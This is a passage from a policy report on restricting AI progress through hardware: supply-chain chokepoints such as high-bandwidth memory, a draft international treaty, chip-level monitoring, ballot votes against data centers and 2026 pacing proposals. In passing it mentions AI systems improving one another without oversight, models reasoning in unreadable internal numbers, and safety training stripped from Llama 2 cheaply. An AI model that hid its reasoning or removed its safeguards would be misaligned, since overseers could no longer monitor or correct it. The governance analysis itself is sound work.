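Programmers can also make up for missing hardware with better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that these reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. Counting this gain alongside the 4.5-fold growth in computing lowers hardware's share of total progress to between 10% and 13%. Running models has become more efficient too. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. The difference probably reflects faster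 memory as well as better software.

The best reply is that algorithms also depend on hardware, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use many chips. Whitfill and colleagues include this in their model, so slower growth in computing eventually slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion. But they assume that computing, not the number of researchers, limits progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a case many people worry about, in which AI systems do the research and improve one another without more chips. If that happened, a freeze on hardware would come too late to prevent it, though it might limit how many such systems could run.

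### Hardware overhang

The strongest argument for slowing hardware is that it may be more stable than pausing training, because chips accumulate during a training pause and create a "hardware overhang". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this problem with Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to halt software progress around 2030 while computing power keeps growing. Computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A's designers estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

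A much smaller overhang could already undermine an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause while their computing power doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. With the paper's illustrative inputs, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after about 19 months. The catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

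If a limit on hardware ended, companies would have to build new factories and data centers before they could use much more computing, and a gigawatt data center alone takes about two years. After a pause on training, by contrast, they could resume a forbidden run the same day. The disk industry's failure to catch up after 2011 also suggests that lost production does not return quickly, although the jump in performance with Blackwell shows that finished designs can. To prevent an overhang, a limit would have to cover the number of chips as well as their quality, because factories could otherwise keep adding chips of the current kind.

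Forethought leans toward holding computing power constant at first while letting software improve slowly, but is unsure that this is safer. Developers short of computing power may turn from large models that write out their reasoning in words to smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. New algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. The argument for limiting hardware first is that governments could allow more chips if the limit proved too strict, whereas few would agree to dismantle data centers they had already built.

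## Which parts of the supply chain would let AI be restricted alone

A freeze on all chip progress would affect phones and hospital computers before it affected AI. A government could instead restrict one product that AI companies buy in large quantities and hardly anyone else needs. How well this would work depends on AI companies' share of the product and on how easily they could outbid other buyers or switch to a substitute.

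### AI's share of each component

The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, measured by value, according to Epoch AI. They also took more than 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging. But they took only about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers, the silicon that manufacturers cut into processors.

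No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately. It estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes by a likely price per wafer, then adding an allowance for the roughly 10% of output that comes from other manufacturers. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It estimated how many went into AI chips by inferring chip sales from the designers' revenue and multiplying them by the silicon in each chip, allowing for defects, unsold stock and the weeks between manufacture and sale. Errors in the assumed prices or sales would change the result, but hardly enough to raise it from 12% to 90%.

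Measuring HBM by value gives extra weight to the newest and most expensive versions, which AI chips use. But the estimate leaves out Chinese AI chips and those of smaller designers, so some of the remaining tenth goes to AI rather than to science or networking.

AI's shares of packaging and logic are both changing. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures show the four designers' share of packaging falling to between 80% and 85%. Their share of logic will probably rise as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process. In 2025 the four used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers. If all of these had come from 3-nanometer lines, which Epoch AI estimates produced about 1.4 million wafers that year, AI would have taken 28% of that process's output.

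Sastry and colleagues earlier estimated a much smaller share for AI, with data-center AI chips making up less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But they counted chips rather than silicon area, and AI chips are very large. If one chip in a hundred is an eight-square-centimeter GPU and the rest are one-square-centimeter phone chips, the GPUs take up 7.5% of the silicon. AI chip production has also grown enormously since 2022.

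### Who would lose from a cut in supply

Suppose a government halved the supply of leading-edge wafers and AI companies outbid everyone else. AI used 12 of every 100 wafers, and other customers used 88. After the cut, AI would still get 12 and the others would share 38, a loss of 57%. AI companies might not always win the bidding, but Epoch AI also thinks they could get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

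Halving the supply of HBM would have the opposite effect. Even if the four designers bought all of the remaining half, they would have 50 units instead of at least 90, a loss of 44% or more. Outbidding other customers wouldn't help them much, because those customers buy at most 10 of the original 100 units.

AI companies could replace some HBM with the graphics memory used in gaming cards. The resulting accelerators would be usable but much slower, since an RTX 5090 gaming card reads its memory at about half the rate of an H100 and a twelfth the rate of a Rubin. Gamers would then compete with AI companies for graphics memory, though buyers of ordinary memory would gain.

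The companies that make HBM would also lose a market worth about $35 billion in 2025. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines to equip them, so a limit would have to cover new factories as well as existing ones.

### The layers compared

Epoch AI's component estimates exclude networking, buildings and power, and nobody seems to have measured AI's share of lithography directly, so the table's entries for these are rougher. The substitutes in the table are judgments about what AI companies would try first.

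| Layer | AI's share | Main bystanders | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Probably near its share of advanced wafers | Makers of phone, PC and memory chips | Machines already installed |
| Leading-edge logic | About 12% in 2025, rising | Phone, PC and networking companies | Outbidding other customers |
| HBM | Over 90% by value | A few scientific processors | Graphics memory |
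| Advanced packaging | Over 90% in 2025, later 80 to 85% | Scientific and networking chips | More chips, each with less memory |
| Links between chips | High for links inside AI racks, lower for InfiniBand | Supercomputing centers | Ethernet, and training methods that send less data |
| Very large clusters | High | National laboratories, advertising and video services | Several smaller clusters |
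| Data-center buildings | 20 to 54% of data-center electricity in 2025 | Web services, banks, hospitals | Converted buildings and cryptocurrency mines |
| Electrical power | Around 1% of the world's electricity or less | Everyone | Private generators and existing connections |

HBM is the best point in the supply chain for restricting AI alone, and packaging is nearly as good. Both come early enough for a few inspectors to monitor most of the supply, but after the point where phone chips take a different route. Like any limit on new chips, restricting either would affect AI only gradually.

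How selectively a limit on clusters would restrict AI depends on where the government sets it. By the export-control measure of performance, one Rubin GPU equals almost nine H100s. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore let a laboratory install 78 of Nvidia's scientific racks, each with 144 Rubin GPUs, but would apply to the largest known AI data centers. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would apply even to a workstation with two Rubins.

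A government that restricted HBM, the most selective layer, would still have to decide how to treat scientific computing. A weather center that bought 1,000 Rubin GPUs would need 8,000 stacks of HBM. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so reserving enough for laboratories would take only a small share of the supply. But the center's GPUs could also train a language model, so an AI company would have a reason to pose as a laboratory or rent time from one. The government would have to check how the GPUs were being used.

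### A draft treaty that limits training

Some proposals therefore restrict the use of chips. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes building superintelligent AI with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

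| Size of training run | Rule | Example of a past run this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | AlexNet, about 10¹⁸ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | Covenant-72B, about 5 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions | Nemotron 3 Ultra, about 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Developers also could not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty. Medical AI and self-driving cars could get exceptions.

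Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s at a site open to inspectors. This threshold follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a legal, unmonitored set could do little forbidden training. Few individuals would be affected, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. But clusters this small would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

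The treaty would harm scientific computing much less than a shortage of chips would, because it limits training but not simulations. A weather center could run its physics programs for as long as it liked. But it would have to register its chips, accept continuous monitoring and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, because the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters. It would also need approval to train a large neural network for forecasting.

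Some monitoring methods could slow scientific simulations. Inspectors might restrict the links between chips, since training needs faster links than running a finished model does, but weather programs need fast links too. Inspectors might also restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other work, but scientists increasingly build 64-bit results out of low-precision arithmetic. If inspectors could not verify how an operator was using its AI hardware, the operator would have to switch it off.

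Two of the treaty's provisions would affect much more than AI. The treaty would restrict research into better ways to make AI-relevant chips, which could also slow progress in phone chips. Members would also need authorization to sell any chip made on a 28-nanometer or newer process to a country outside the treaty, whether or not the chip was related to AI. Scher and colleagues also want to limit research into algorithms, because they fear that better ones would eventually make home computers dangerous. They accept that their plan would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

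### Checking use from inside the chip

Inspectors might have less to check if chips reported their own activity. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

A building's electricity use is easy to measure, but it isn't enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation. Programs that also analyze network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, at least when users were not trying to hide it. That accuracy might still be too low for a scientific center. If 50 of a center's 1,000 jobs train neural networks and the rest are simulations, a program that is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 simulations.

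A chip could count its operations directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. One alternative spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working unless it receives a valid license. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it can read all the instructions and data going in and out.

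Aarne and Petrie's proposal relies on such a processor. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished chips to catch tampering at the factory. If they tested one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 altered ones.

A guarantee processor would in principle suit scientists well, because it could confirm that a machine had done no forbidden training without revealing what the machine had simulated. But no published study has established how much the extra processor would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, so a program begun now would not cover most chips until about 2032 to 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that owners could retrofit existing chips in perhaps one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

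### Votes against data centers

American voters have supported a much less selective approach, which is to restrict data center construction. Data centers lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes on November 3, 2026 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The measures, in 10 states, would restrict construction in various ways, according to the CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

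Voters who opposed data centers were mostly protecting their towns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure among their concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution. A rule written for these reasons need not distinguish AI data centers from those used for banking or video, which use as much water and land per megawatt if the cooling is the same.

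Restrictions on new data centers would still affect AI more than its share of existing ones suggests. If AI servers' share of data-center electricity rose from 20% to 31% in 2026, as Gartner estimates, and total consumption grew by 17%, as it did in 2025, AI would account for about 96% of the growth. A nationwide ban on new data centers would therefore mainly stop AI projects at first, though developers mostly respond to a local ban by building in another town.

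Texas may go further. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end data centers' sales tax exemption, which is projected to cost about $3.3 billion. Ending it would raise costs for every kind of data center, but a company buying expensive GPUs would probably pay far more than one renting out web servers.

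### The case against any restriction

Opponents can accept that HBM is used almost entirely for AI and still object to restricting it, because people who use AI have legitimate needs too. Narrow controls also carry many of the same risks as broad ones. If a government rations HBM, its officials decide which companies can compete, and large companies will lobby them. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could gain this kind of influence and that hackers could take over a remote switch for disabling chips.

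Restrictions on large clusters may also miss some dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, so a harmful biological model of similar size might not need a large cluster. Researchers also removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models on a single GPU for $200.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The strength of this reply depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Sastry and colleagues suggest a more modest test, restricting computing in advance only when the possible harm is too great to compensate for afterward. People who expect AI accidents to be local and repairable would usually prefer fines and lawsuits, but people who see even a small chance of extinction would not.

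### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. His plan received more attention in Washington than any other in late 2026, but it would not restrict chips or buildings. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported the call but policymakers were divided. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially if led by a company that was winning the race.

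*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, sets out principles for legislation. The most novel is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

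Such a wait would apply only to a few AI companies and leave everyone else's computing alone, but it would be much weaker than a limit on hardware. The companies could keep buying chips and serving customers during the wait, which risks a hardware overhang. Officials would also need to know how a company was using its models internally, which is harder to observe than a shipment of memory.

The November plan was still only a proposal in early December and had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Parekh points out that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so any bill would face committees under different control than when Amodei made the proposal.
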